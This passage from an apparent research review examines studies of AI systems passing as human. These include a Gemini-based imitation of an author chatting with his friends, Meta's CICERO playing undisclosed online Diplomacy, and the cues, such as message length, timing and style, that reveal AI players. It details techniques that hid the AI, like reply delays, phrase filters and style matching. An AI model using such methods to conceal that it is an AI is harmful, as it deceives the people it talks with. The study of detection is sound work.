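The AI imitates the paper's lead author, who was 29. It runs on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. During the game, the program searches his old messages and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers did not train the model on his messages. The archive holds 434,085 messages from six platforms, dated 2013 to 2024, and he wrote 39% of them.

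The author also took a 120-question personality test and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography, and the team described his writing habits. That description mattered for details like "ok2", a piece of Indonesian slang he uses, which the model had treated as a typo. Each reply then takes four steps:

1. The program uses the current chat as a search query and retrieves the 50 most similar excerpts from the archive.
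2. It combines them with the personality scores, style description, autobiography, chat and time left in one long prompt.
3. Gemini writes a reply. Its instructions are to imitate this person, stay on topic and invent no facts. They don't mention an interrogator, a rival or a game to win.
4. The program waits at least ten seconds after the incoming message, then types out the reply at 40 words a minute.

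The imitation depended on which messages it drew on. An early version that used only WhatsApp, where the author wrote to his family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only his Tinder messages flirted aggressively.

### What the friends knew

Twenty of the author's friends took part in ten pairs. All were men who had known him for between 2 and 13 years. Each pair played three rounds, and the researchers misled them in two:

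| Round | Who was really playing | What the friends believed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One friend questioned the AI, which sat in the author's place, and the other friend, who was imitating the author | The author was playing |
| 2 | The author questioned both friends | The same, correctly |
| 3 | Each friend separately questioned the author and the AI | The two friends were playing together |

The researchers did not tell the friends about the AI until a debriefing, after all three rounds and a closing interview. CICERO, an AI built by Meta, also played online Diplomacy games without the other players being told.

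Nobody in this study answered the question "Which of these players is the AI?" In Round 1, the interrogator's question had no right answer because the author was absent, so the choice shows only which imitation was more convincing. In Round 3, there was a right answer, but a friend who gave it had recognised the author and probably thought the other player was a human impersonator.

### Why neither result differs from chance

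In Round 1, interrogators chose the AI over the author's friend in 7 of 10 games. In Round 3, they chose the author over the AI in 13 of 20, a chance-corrected score of 0.30.

The *p*-values come from comparing the results with tosses of a fair coin. Ten tosses give seven or more heads 17% of the time and seven or more tails just as often, so *p* = 0.34. Twenty tosses give a split of 13 to 7 or wider 26% of the time, so *p* = 0.26. Results like these are therefore common when everyone guesses.

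Wellyanto and colleagues say that samples of this size can detect only large effects. A calculation with the same test shows how large:

| | Round 1: AI chosen over friend | Round 3: author chosen over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 7 of 10 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 40% to 89% | 43% to 82% |
| Smallest count above half with *p* < 0.05 | 9 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| True rate needed for an 80% chance of such a result | about 92% | about 80% |
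| Chance of such a result if the observed rate is the true one | 15% | 25% |

If friends can pick the author 65% of the time, a study with 20 games would fail to detect that three times out of four. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 90 games. The Round 3 result is compatible both with friends recognising him four times out of five and with friends being unable to recognise him at all, so it doesn't show that the system is as convincing as he is.

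There are other reasons for caution about Round 3. The author was answering two chats at once, while each game had its own copy of the AI, so he may have seemed less like himself than usual. Both friends had already read the AI's messages in Round 1, and one had spent that round imitating the author. The author also helped build the system, designed the study and chose the participants from among his friends.

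The Round 1 results suggest that the AI impersonates people better than their friends do, but the all-human games point slightly the other way. Human impersonators beat the real target in 43% of those games, while the AI beat the real author in 35% of the games it played. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the two sets of games had different players. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that the AI is the better impersonator.

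### Did anyone suspect an AI?

The closing interview is the study's only evidence on whether the friends noticed an AI. The interviewers first asked about strategies in the game. Then they asked the friends to imagine that one or more players had been an AI and to say whether they would have played differently. They asked, "Were you ever suspicious that one of the participants was an AI?" only after that. Anyone who answered yes had to point to the message that made them suspicious.

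Wellyanto and colleagues base their claim that the system passed as human on the 14 of 20 friends who reported no suspicion. Those reports are reasonable evidence that most of the friends played without thinking of an AI, particularly as the question gave them a broad hint. But they don't provide a detection rate, because the 14 had not been looking for an AI.

The six players' answers are also hard to interpret. The hint may have created doubts they didn't have during the game. The researchers don't report whether the messages these players pointed to came from the AI. They also didn't ask the all-human groups the same question, so the study can't show how often players suspect a real person. The interviews seem to have been done in groups, as in the earlier study, in which case one friend could have influenced the other. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval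 for the 30% runs from about 15% to 52%.

The cover story probably reduced suspicion. The friends expected one player to be a person imperfectly impersonating the author, so they could attribute odd messages to a poor impression. The chatbot Max had similar cover on *The Circle* because some of the other players were human impostors.

Suspicion can also stay low without impostors. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 people that they would chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week, for a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was secretly an AI with an invented identity. Some participants reported brief doubts about it, usually because it seemed to know so much. They had no reason to look for a machine either, and they saw far more messages in a week than players see in a ten-minute game.

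### What gave the system away

The author's friends mostly found the imitation overdone. One mentioned "the overuse of emojis", and another kept seeing a laughing emoji followed by a sweating one. A third noticed three messages in the same format, each opening with "Yo bruh". The AI also copied the author's "let's gooooo" but used it early in a chat, while he tends to save it for the end.

The AI's replies were sometimes too complete. One friend described a last message that responded to everything at once, like a wrap-up paragraph. The program's design may have contributed, since it held back new messages while the model was writing. In a busy chat, the model could then have several messages to answer in its next reply.

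The AI was also too passive. One friend said that it sounded like the author, but that the author would have been more proactive. Another called the players incompetent and expected the author to push back, but the AI did not react. When New Orleans came up, the author mentioned his trip there for a bachelor party with one of the friends, and the AI did not respond to this. The copies in DoppelBot had the opposite fault and kept announcing their hobbies.

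Wellyanto and colleagues suspect that the prompt caused some of this, because its instruction to stay on topic discourages both arguments and reminiscing. The prompt can't explain everything, since it also forbade repeated messages. The weaknesses fit the results of *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for imitating individuals, in which models reproduced vocabulary and opinions better than tone and memories.

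Writing style also helped the AI. Of the seven friends who chose it over the author in Round 3, five said they had relied on writing style. None of the six who suspected an AI mentioned speed. The system took about 25 seconds per turn, close to the human median of 26.

### Friends and strangers as judges

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that people who know the target are harder to fool than strangers. They used a volunteer's ten-year message archive to build five imitations on a small language model. Judges then saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed with the five artificial ones, and ranked all six by how likely each was to be real. The seven acquaintances put the real answer first more often than any imitation. The five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real answers.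 With so few judges, one person's taste could have strongly affected the results, and people can rank written answers more carefully than they can judge a live chat.

An older experiment shows the same pattern. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024) trained GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and mixed each of his real answers with four artificial ones. Experts on Dennett picked the real answer about half the time, compared with 20% by chance (reported on Schwitzgebel's blog, 2022). Ordinary participants were near chance. Familiarity doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. In Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand's *The Wade Test* (2024), employees recognised AI-written answers in the style of their own chief executive only 59% of the time.

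The largest live test with acquaintances is *IMPersona*, by Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025). In it, 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with a partner who was either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person. Unlike the author's friends, they knew that an AI was possible. The score below averages the judges' accuracy on real people and on each AI, and corrects for chance:

| Partner | Judged to be the real person | Chance-corrected score |
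|---|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the person's messages | 44.4% | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt only | 25.0% | 0.46 |
| o1, prompt only | 12.5% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 5.4% | 0.65 |

All four AIs could also look up facts about the person they were impersonating in a store of memories. The smallest model did best, apparently because it had learned the person's writing style from their messages. The models that relied on a prompt were detectable because they were too enthusiastic, and the trained ones because they changed the subject abruptly.

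The judges also mistook a real acquaintance for an AI in almost 30% of cases. Judges who texted the person more often were more accurate, but closeness did not predict accuracy. Even siblings struggled if they seldom wrote to each other, perhaps because they didn't know how the other typed.

Questions about the present reliably exposed the AI, such as where the person was at that moment or what they thought of the recent Super Bowl halftime show. The Personal Imitation Game bans most such questions, which may be one reason even its human interrogators did little better than chance.

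## CICERO in online Diplomacy

The 82 people who played against Meta's CICERO in an online Diplomacy league in 2022 did not know that an AI was playing, like the friends in the Personal Imitation Game. None of them wrote during a game that an opponent might be an AI, and Meta's researchers concluded that CICERO had passed as human. But the players' silence is weak evidence of what they believed. In a later study, players knew that an AI was in the game and had to say which opponents it controlled. By the end of a game they scored 0.81 out of 1, but someone who called every opponent an AI would have scored about the same.

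### How Diplomacy works

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 supply centres wins outright. In each spring and autumn turn, players first negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. An attack fails if both sides are equally strong, so an attacker usually needs support from a second unit, which often belongs to another player. Players therefore need allies, but their promises to each other aren't binding.

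Diplomacy isn't a social deduction game in the strict sense, because nobody has a secret role. Everyone knows who is playing France, and all the players have the same goal, but they hide their plans. If an AI takes one of the seats, its identity as an AI is as hidden as it would be in Mafia, and players have more reason to care about it. A player who knows that Germany is a machine may be able to exploit it or turn the others against it.

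### How CICERO chooses its moves and messages

CICERO has three main parts, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A planner predicts what the other players will do, based on the board and on CICERO's conversations with them, and chooses CICERO's orders. A language model then writes messages that fit those orders and the orders CICERO is trying to get the recipient to submit. Finally, a set of filters rejects poor messages.

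The planner matters for detection because odd moves can give an AI away as well as odd messages can. According to Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, it begins with a shortlist of 35 possible sets of orders for each player, picked because a human in that position would be relatively likely to choose them. From its own shortlist, CICERO plays the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

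*u*(*a*) + λ log *τ*(*a*).

Here *u*(*a*) is the expected final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *τ*(*a*) is the estimated probability that a human would choose *a* after the same conversations. The constant λ, set to 0.003, controls how much human habits count. If people choose one set of orders ten times less often than another, the rarer set loses 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.007, and CICERO will still play it if it raises the expected score by more than that. The formula therefore allows quite unusual moves, and the shortlist probably does more to keep CICERO's play looking human.

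CICERO's language model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a third as many as the small Llama model that most Mafia players recognised as an AI. But Meta trained it on nearly 13 million messages from human Diplomacy games, so it learned how people write in this game. The Mafia agent had only a prompt telling it to be casual. For the first message of a game, when there was no conversation to continue, the program gave CICERO two messages written by Diplomacy experts as models of style.

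The filters include 16 classifiers trained to tell real human messages from spoiled ones. Brown and colleagues made the spoiled messages by swapping place names, cutting out parts of the preceding conversation and having weaker language models write replacements. If any classifier assigned a high enough probability that a message was nonsense, the program discarded it. In the league games, the program discarded 53% of the language model's messages this way.

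These classifiers learned to recognise deliberately damaged text. They did not test whether CICERO could pass as human, and a message could pass all 16 and still sound like a machine, but they did remove many of the mistakes most likely to make an opponent suspicious. Simpler filters blocked runs of very short messages and messages that repeated an earlier one word for word in the same turn. Another blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the model tended to produce false personal details. This may have made CICERO seem a little impersonal, but it left fewer false claims that later messages could contradict.

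Brown and colleagues also worried that unnaturally timed messages could reveal the AI. They trained a model to predict when a person would write next, but it often scheduled messages too close to the end of the turn or after it, so they used it only to decide whether CICERO should write at all. CICERO then sent each message after 15 seconds, or later if the computation took longer. An opponent who timed the replies might have noticed that none came sooner.

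### The 2022 league

CICERO played 40 games on the website webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It entered a "blitz" league, in which players have five minutes to negotiate each turn and a game takes less than two hours. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

The supplement lists how many games each of the 82 opponents played with CICERO. The numbers add up to 240, so each of the 40 games had one CICERO and six humans. Thirty-seven opponents met CICERO only once. Eighteen met it at least five times, including two who played it 11 times each, and these 18 account for 129 of the 240 encounters. These frequent opponents had the best chance of noticing something odd, but the site hid usernames during games, so they could not easily tell whether they had met the same strange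 player before.

The researchers did not tell players that an AI was in their game, and Brown and colleagues give two reasons. They wanted to see how well CICERO could pass as a human when nobody had been warned. They also expected warned players to try to identify the AI and then favour it or refuse to cooperate with it, which would make the comparison with human players unfair.

The second reason was that in earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the AI so that they could attack it. They had only the moves to go on and often failed. After the league trial, the researchers told all the participants about CICERO and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

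Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO "passed as a human player for 40 games of Diplomacy with 82 distinct players". Their evidence is that no message sent during a game indicated that a player believed an AI was playing. They add that one player mentioned in a chat after a game suspecting that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but that this did not lead other players to detect CICERO. They don't report what made the player suspicious or how sure the player was. But the suspicion was correct, so this player is a possible exception to the claim about 82 players.

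### Why silence proves little

The absence of accusations shows that few players say unprompted that they suspect an AI. If each player had a 4% chance of typing such a suspicion during a game, the chance that none of the 82 players did so would be about 3.5%. But many more players could have suspected an AI than would write it, and the number who could have identified CICERO if asked could be higher still.

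A Diplomacy player who suspects that an opponent is an AI also has good reasons not to say so. Telling the suspected AI achieves nothing. Telling a rival may be useful, but it uses up part of a five-minute negotiation and gives away information the player might prefer to exploit alone. The players in the earlier experiments wanted to identify the AI so that they could attack it, which they could do without announcing their suspicions.

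A player who shared a suspicion that CICERO was an AI would most likely have done so in a private conversation with another human, which CICERO could not see. Bakhtin and colleagues refer to "in-game messages" without specifying whether they searched messages between humans. If they read only CICERO's own conversations, the lack of suspicion in those messages is even weaker evidence that no one suspected it.

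It is unclear whether the Meta team asked players if any opponent had been a computer. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) write in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that the team did so afterward. Brown and colleagues describe the disclosure and the request for consent, but they don't mention such a question or report any answers. If the answers exist, they would be much better evidence than the silence.

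The format of the league also made CICERO harder to identify. It sent 5,277 messages in 40 games, or about 132 a game. Each of its six opponents received about 22 of these, spread over as many as 16 negotiation periods. In a typical turn, a player read one or two messages from CICERO while also negotiating with five other people. Over a game, that is more text than a judge sees in a five-minute Turing test, but the judge can give the conversation their full attention.

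CICERO made mistakes that a careful reader could have caught. Diplomacy experts rated 126 of its messages before filtering and found that about 13% were inconsistent with the state of the board. The filters caught many such errors, but not all. In a test game, CICERO, playing Austria, asked a researcher playing Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move. The researcher pointed out the contradiction.

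Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such errors raised little suspicion because players had little time and because people sometimes make similar mistakes. Both explanations are plausible. Someone running six negotiations at once can easily forget what he proposed to Italy. Diplomacy players also expect one another to lie, so a contradiction has an obvious human explanation. The researchers say that longer negotiation periods could be a harder test.

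Private messages also helped CICERO avoid detection. Each opponent saw only part of what CICERO wrote, whereas the Mafia players all read the same chat. If CICERO sent nearly the same greeting to France and Turkey, neither player would know unless they compared messages.

webDiplomacy does have a general notice telling users that the site takes part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. The notice might have made some players more suspicious, or it might have reassured them, because a reader could reasonably conclude that AI agents appear only in those modes and that league opponents are people. Without knowing who had read the notice, nobody can say which effect was stronger.

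Not telling players that CICERO was an AI was a sensible way to measure its skill, since nobody could gang up on it for being a machine. The secrecy also created the right conditions for testing whether CICERO could pass as a person. That was the researchers' first reason for secrecy, but the test also required some record of what each player believed before learning that CICERO was an AI.

### When players know that an AI is present

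Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games and told the players beforehand that they would face a computer. Each game had two to four humans, and CICERO filled the other seats. Across all games, humans took 69 seats and CICERO took 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game. Each game lasted about three hours, so the humans played for more than 200 hours in total. Negotiation periods lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league. The humans and CICERO exchanged 27,665 messages.

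During the game, the human players recorded whether they thought each opposing power was a human or an AI. Wongkamjan and colleagues score these guesses with an F-score, which combines precision and recall. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. Players in their first game against CICERO reached 0.77, and those who had played against it before did better. The researchers conclude that people can identify CICERO reliably, though not perfectly, and that it can no longer pass as human once people know that such agents may be playing.

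That conclusion is stronger than the scores justify, because most of the opponents were AIs. In a typical game, with three humans and four CICEROs, each human judged four AIs and two humans. The table shows what different ways of answering would score in that game, assuming the F-score measures how well players found the AIs. The last column, calculated as for TuringHotel, is the share of AIs found minus the share of humans accused.

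| How a player answers | AIs found | Humans accused | F-score | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for each opponent | 50% | 50% | 0.57 | 0 |
| Calls everyone an AI | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Finds most AIs, with some false accusations | 81% | 38% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Names only AIs, but misses a third of them | 68% | 0% | 0.81 | 0.68 |

A player flipping a coin would get the first-turn score of 0.58. A player who called everyone an AI would score between 0.76 and 0.81 over all 24 games, which is in line with the final score of 0.81. The rise might therefore mean that the players learned to recognise CICERO, or only that they became more likely to answer "AI".

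The advantage of returning players has the same two explanations. They may have remembered how CICERO writes and plays, or realised that it usually fills most of the seats. We could tell which from the number of humans that players wrongly accused, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report it. They also don't say whether the F-score treats "AI" or "human" as the positive answer. If it were "human", calling everyone human would score only 0.50 in a typical game, and 0.81 would be impressive.

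The players were not especially confident in spotting the AIs. In a survey with 42 responses, 29% agreed that they were able to identify all the AIs, 33% disagreed and the rest were neutral. A player who disagreed could still have recognised most of them.

These games are also hard to compare with the 2022 league because the players were warned, had twice as much time and faced several copies of CICERO in the same game. Someone negotiating with four copies could notice that they sounded alike, as some students apparently did with the identical agents in Avalon. A single CICERO among six humans would have been harder to find, even after a warning.

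### What could have given CICERO away

Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report which signs the players relied on, but they found some possible ones. CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat, nearly twice the human average of 107. Humans may have sent fewer partly because they lost more territory and had less left to negotiate about. The researchers also describe CICERO's communication as more transactional than that of top human players, who put more effort into building alliances.

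CICERO's moves may have been another sign. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop CICERO, noticed unusual strategies in Diplodocus, a related Meta agent for the version of the game without messages. It often abandoned areas that human players would consider vital and pushed into places that were easier to defend. Experienced players learn to avoid this, so they might find it suspicious. But a beginner could play the same way, and the earlier experiments suggest that moves alone are often not enough to identify an AI.

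### How people treated CICERO

The players in the 2024 games treated CICERO differently from the human players. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or a lie. They also entered their planned orders before each negotiation, so Wongkamjan and colleagues could see whether a conversation had changed their plans. The researchers found broken promises and successful suggestions with a program that extracts proposed moves from messages and compares them with the orders.

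| Measure | Between a human and CICERO | Between two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that the human sender marked as lies | 5.3% of 5,151 | 2.0% of 2,276 |
| Messages that the human recipient thought were lies | 14.4% of 6,960 | 7.1% of 2,276 |
| Messages with a commitment that the sender broke | 0.8% (CICERO as sender) | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked on a human | 10.9% (CICERO as sender) | 21.1% |

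Per message, humans lied to CICERO between two and three times as often as they lied to one another. They told 273 lies to CICERO and 45 to one another, but they also sent CICERO more than twice as many messages. The table adjusts for this. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead divide both counts by all the messages that humans sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference.

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to CICERO strategically because they believed it would not hold a grudge. If so, recognising an opponent as an AI may not by itself make people lie more. The belief would be partly justified, since CICERO's planner does not account for how a conversation might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, although its models do receive earlier messages and recent moves as input.

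However, the researchers don't separate lies by players who had recognised CICERO from lies by players who thought it was human. CICERO was also usually the stronger player, and people may lie more to whoever is threatening them. A few habitual liars could also account for much of the difference. The study recorded both the lies and the players' guesses about each opponent, so someone with the data could check whether players lied more after deciding that an opponent was an AI.

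The players could not have chosen to lie more often to AIs without some idea of which opponents were AIs, so the difference in lying is some evidence that they recognised CICERO. This evidence doesn't depend on the ambiguous F-score, but it would be stronger if the human and AI opponents had been equally threatening and talkative.

The players also suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected humans, although CICERO seems to have broken its commitments about half as often as humans did. They may have distrusted it because they thought it was an AI. Or they may have mistaken its errors for lies, since a player who proposes a move and then objects to it looks dishonest even if they didn't intend to deceive anyone.

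CICERO seems honest partly because it was designed to base its messages on the orders it intends to give. The measurements of its honesty are rough, though. When checked against expert judgement, only about half of the broken commitments that the detection program flagged were real. The program also can't detect a false promise of friendship that mentions no specific move. The figures support the claim that CICERO broke fewer promises about moves, but they don't cover every kind of deception.

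The persuasion results are consistent with players discounting advice from a suspected machine, but CICERO may simply have been less convincing. It was no better at persuading other copies of itself, which had no prejudice against AIs, than at persuading humans, and succeeded in 7.0% of attempts with those copies. In 31% of survey responses, players disagreed that they had been able to make plans with other players, and in 52% they disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs.

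CICERO won 20 of the 24 games despite the humans' distrust, though it held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. It also averaged more supply centres than humans did with each of the seven powers. Being recognised evidently did not cripple it, but two to four humans could hardly unite against three to five CICEROs. Meta's researchers may still have been right to fear that six humans would gang up on a single AI if warned about it.

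The messages marked as lies also show that detecting a liar is different from detecting a machine. Humans told each other 45 lies, and the recipients caught five. They marked 162 messages from other humans as lies, so about 97% of those accusations were wrong. Marking the same number of messages at random would have caught about three lies, so players were barely better than chance at telling when another human was lying, whatever they had learned about which opponents were AIs.

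### Later games with human players

Some of the same researchers later used CICERO as an adviser. For *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran 12 games with 41 players. CICERO still played some of the powers, but it also suggested moves and messages to the humans. Experienced players accepted 3.4% of the suggested messages and 6.4% of the suggested moves, while beginners accepted 6.3% and 32.6%.

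Gu and colleagues found that many of the players' own messages were minor variations on CICERO's advice. Where CICERO proposed "bounce in Galicia again?", for example, one player asked the same thing in a full sentence. The low rate for messages therefore doesn't necessarily mean that CICERO's writing didn't sound like something a person would want to send. People may have agreed with the content and preferred their own words, or had already started typing.

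The study doesn't report whether anyone could identify the AI players, and its design would have made that question harder to answer. The acceptance rates imply that humans sent about 190 messages written by CICERO. An opponent who recognized one of those messages as machine-written could have wrongly concluded that the sender was an AI.

More recent work has moved from CICERO to general-purpose language models. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and models negotiate, which could help explain how players might recognise a model. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets almost any language model play the full game against other models, and lists human opponents as a possible extension. Its persuasion experiments tested only whether one AI could manipulate another, so they don't show whether a human player would recognise either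 as an AI.

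## Which signs give an AI player away

In the 2024 Diplomacy games, CICERO sent nearly twice as many messages per seat as the humans did, but nobody knows whether its opponents noticed. Message count is a cue, an observable feature of a player's messages or behaviour that a judge may use to identify an AI. A cue's validity is how well it separates AIs from humans, and its use is how closely people's accusations follow it. The two can differ greatly, as in the Mafia games with the larger model, where players seem to have made almost no use of a fairly valid cue.

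Researchers can measure a sign's validity from the chats alone, for example by counting words or typos. To measure whether judges use the sign, they also need the judges' answers, and false accusations are especially informative. If players suspect anyone who writes long messages, the humans they wrongly accuse should write longer messages than the other humans. Eckhaus and colleagues don't report whether this was true of the humans the Mafia players accused.

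Most studies ask players what made them suspicious. The answers show what players noticed, or think they noticed, but a cue that many players mention may not help identify the AI, as was the case with correct grammar in DoppelBot.

### Measurements and players' remarks

The table sorts the main evidence by cue. The last column gives the clearest gaps, including designs that hid a cue from the judges.

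| Cue | Measured in | Only remarks in | No evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message length | Mafia, DoppelBot, TuringHotel | Personal Imitation Game | Finnish Turing test (lengths matched) |
| Number of messages | Mafia, DoppelBot, TuringHotel, Diplomacy | – | Turing tests with strict turns |
| Timing | Mafia, Personal Imitation Game | DoppelBot | Finnish Turing test (answers shown together) |
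| Repetition | Mafia | DoppelBot, Personal Imitation Game | – |
| Spelling and grammar | TuringHotel, *Human or Not?* | DoppelBot, Mastodon | Mafia |
| Politeness and formality | *Human or Not?*, Finnish Turing test | Reddit threads | Mafia |
| Hedging | DoppelBot | – | Mafia, apart from one printed chat |
| Uniformity of style | Mafia, but only between games | Mastodon, Personal Imitation Game | – |
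| Failure to accuse or take initiative | – | DoppelBot, Werewolf, Personal Imitation Game | Mafia |
| Missing knowledge of the surroundings | DoppelBot, three-party Turing test | – | Mafia |

Message length is the only cue measured in several games that differed in the same direction each time, with AIs writing longer messages than people. The number of messages varied much more. The AIs in TuringHotel sent about 3.5 times as many messages as people, while the copies in DoppelBot sent about half as many as the children. The Mafia agents sent about as many as people or fewer, because their program steered them towards an average share. Message count therefore probably reflects a program's rule for when to speak more than a general tendency of AI players.

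Uniformity is harder to judge from the published figures. The large Mafia model's average message length had a standard deviation of 0.98 words from game to game, compared with 1.73 for people and 3.46 for the small model. But a player who sees the agent in only one game can't notice that its average message length was similar in the others. Sameness within a single chat might give it away, but the published averages don't show that.

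The evidence on missing knowledge is also incomplete, because the DoppelBot and Turing-test counts measure how often judges asked about the surroundings, but not how often an AI got the answer wrong.

The idea that AI players accuse others less often than people do comes only from players' remarks, and none of the game studies measured it. It would be easy to check because Schumacher et al. and Eckhaus et al. have released their game data.

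### What message length could have revealed in Mafia

Each human in the Mafia games could have tried to identify the AI by message length alone, naming the other player whose messages were longest on average. This would work if the AI's average was higher than that of every other human. The 12 games with the large model averaged 7.42 players, so each human would have compared the AI with an average of 5.42 other humans.

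Across all 33 games, the humans' averages had a mean of 3.97 words per message and a standard deviation of 1.73. The large model averaged 6.57 words, which is (6.57 − 3.97) / 1.73 = 1.50 standard deviations above the human mean. If the human averages follow a normal curve, about 93.4% of people fall below that point, and the chance that all 5.42 others do is 0.934^5.42, or about 69%.

The AI's own average also varied between games, so the full calculation has to cover all its possible values. With *N* players, the expected detection rate is

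∫ *f*(*x*) *F*(*x*)^(*N* − 2) d*x*.

Here *f* is the normal curve for the AI's average message length, and *F*(*x*) is the share of humans whose average is below *x*. The length rule would achieve about 64% for the large model and 89% for the small one, whose games averaged 7.86 players. The players achieved 14.86% and 59.6%. After correcting for chance, the rule would score about 0.57 and 0.87, and the players −0.01 and 0.53.

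The calculation treats the players in a game as independent draws from one pool, which is only roughly right. People in the same chat may copy each other's style, and the agent was prompted to do the same. The human averages are also probably skewed to the right, because nobody can write fewer than one word per message and a few people write far more than the rest. Using a lognormal curve for humans, which has that shape, instead of a normal one lowers both estimates by about three points.

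Another simplification has the opposite effect. The human figures cover all 33 games, but people seem to have written shorter messages in the large-model games, averaging about 3.6 words. Using that mean with the same spread raises the estimate for the large model to about 73%. The released chats would allow an exact count instead of these approximations.

Message count would have been far less useful. The large model posted less often than people did, but many humans were quiet too. By the same method, naming the quietest player would have been right only about 15% of the time, no better than guessing.

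Even attentive players couldn't fairly be expected to score 64%. The rule depends on hindsight, since nobody had told them that the AI would be the wordiest player. They would also have had to keep a running average of everyone's message length. A large-model game had about 86 messages, only about five of them from the AI, and the AI's were less than three words longer than a typical person's. Calculating the averages would reveal that difference, but someone arguing about who is mafia probably wouldn't notice it. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that the large model went undetected because its messages were indistinguishable from human ones.

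### Politeness, formality and hedging

Social deduction games provide little evidence on whether being too polite gives an AI player away. The best figures come from *Human or Not?*, which is not a social deduction game. Partners there recognised rude people as human more often than overly polite people, so they evidently treated politeness as a sign of a machine. The figures don't show whether they were right to, because that depends on how often the bots and the people were each polite.

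West and Fendt (2025), in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*, argue that formality does give language models away in Avalon. They quote AI players' lines from three other papers, one of which begins "It's important to maintain a strong team dynamic". They say such lines are easy to recognise as machine-written because they are too formal and lack nuance, and few people would write them during a game. That sounds right, but West and Fendt chose the lines as illustrations and did not test whether players could recognise them.

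Their point about nuance is also about hedging, which means softening a claim with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". The version of Avalon they studied gives players a reason to hedge. One Good player, Merlin, knows who is Evil, and even if Good succeeds in three missions, Evil can still win by correctly naming him. So Merlin has to steer the others without sounding too well informed, and his teammates have reason to be vague too, so that he doesn't stand out. An AI that always states its view plainly could look odd in such a game, or just like a bad player.

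West and Fendt's program Avalocution hedges without using a language model. It adds speech to DeepRole, an older AI that plays Avalon but can't talk. Avalocution has about 100 message templates, each with a minimum level of confidence. It writes "this pick has no spies" only if it is at least 90% confident that the proposed team contains no Evil players. The vaguer "wow, interesting pick" requires only 30%. Among the messages it is confident enough to use, it prioritises those that closely match its confidence and add to what it has already said.

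Thirty students each played three games against these bots, and 26 of them agreed that a human could reasonably have written the messages. Experience with Avalon made no significant difference, with 15 of 18 experienced players and 11 of 12 newcomers agreeing. The students knew they were playing against bots and had no human messages to compare, so these figures don't measure how often players can detect a bot. But they suggest that informality is easy to imitate. The players particularly enjoyed rude lines such as "reject this trash", which a program can produce from a list.

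It is also unclear whether hedging suggests a human or an AI. In DoppelBot, the AI copies sounded more certain than the children, so hedging would have pointed towards a human. In a chat that Eckhaus and colleagues print, hedging drew attention to the AI. The agent, playing as Jackie, said it was still thinking, then added "i dont know yet what my thoughts are still figuring it out". The other players had mostly been saying hello. Two seconds later, one of them replied, "Jackie still thinking? we just started". Jackie was both mafia and an AI, and the player may have suspected only that Jackie was mafia.

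### Reading a chat without taking part

Some cues appear only when a judge probes for them, for example by asking what colour the wall is. Someone who reads the conversation afterwards has only what the participants wrote. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) call judging from a transcript a displaced Turing test. They took 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party Turing test, half with human witnesses and half with AI witnesses, and had 109 students read 50 each.

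The students correctly identified 48.6% of the witnesses, while the judges who had held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time. After correcting for chance, the students scored −0.03 and the judges 0.30. The students called the most convincing GPT-4 witness human 78% of the time, compared with 58.2% for real people. They identified ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their errors.

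Part of the difference may come from who the judges were. The researchers recruited the live judges through social media, while the students read transcripts for course credit. The students also could not see how quickly a witness replied.

The students were less accurate on longer transcripts, even though these contain more evidence. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the live judges ended some chats early because a witness had already given itself away. If so, the short transcripts were easier to judge, and the result doesn't mean that extra text lowers accuracy.

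Many students began by checking for formality or good grammar, but later came to suspect witnesses who used too much slang or sounded too casual. Their accuracy rose slightly over the 50 transcripts, although nobody told them which answers were right. This is modest evidence of learning (*p* = 0.041).

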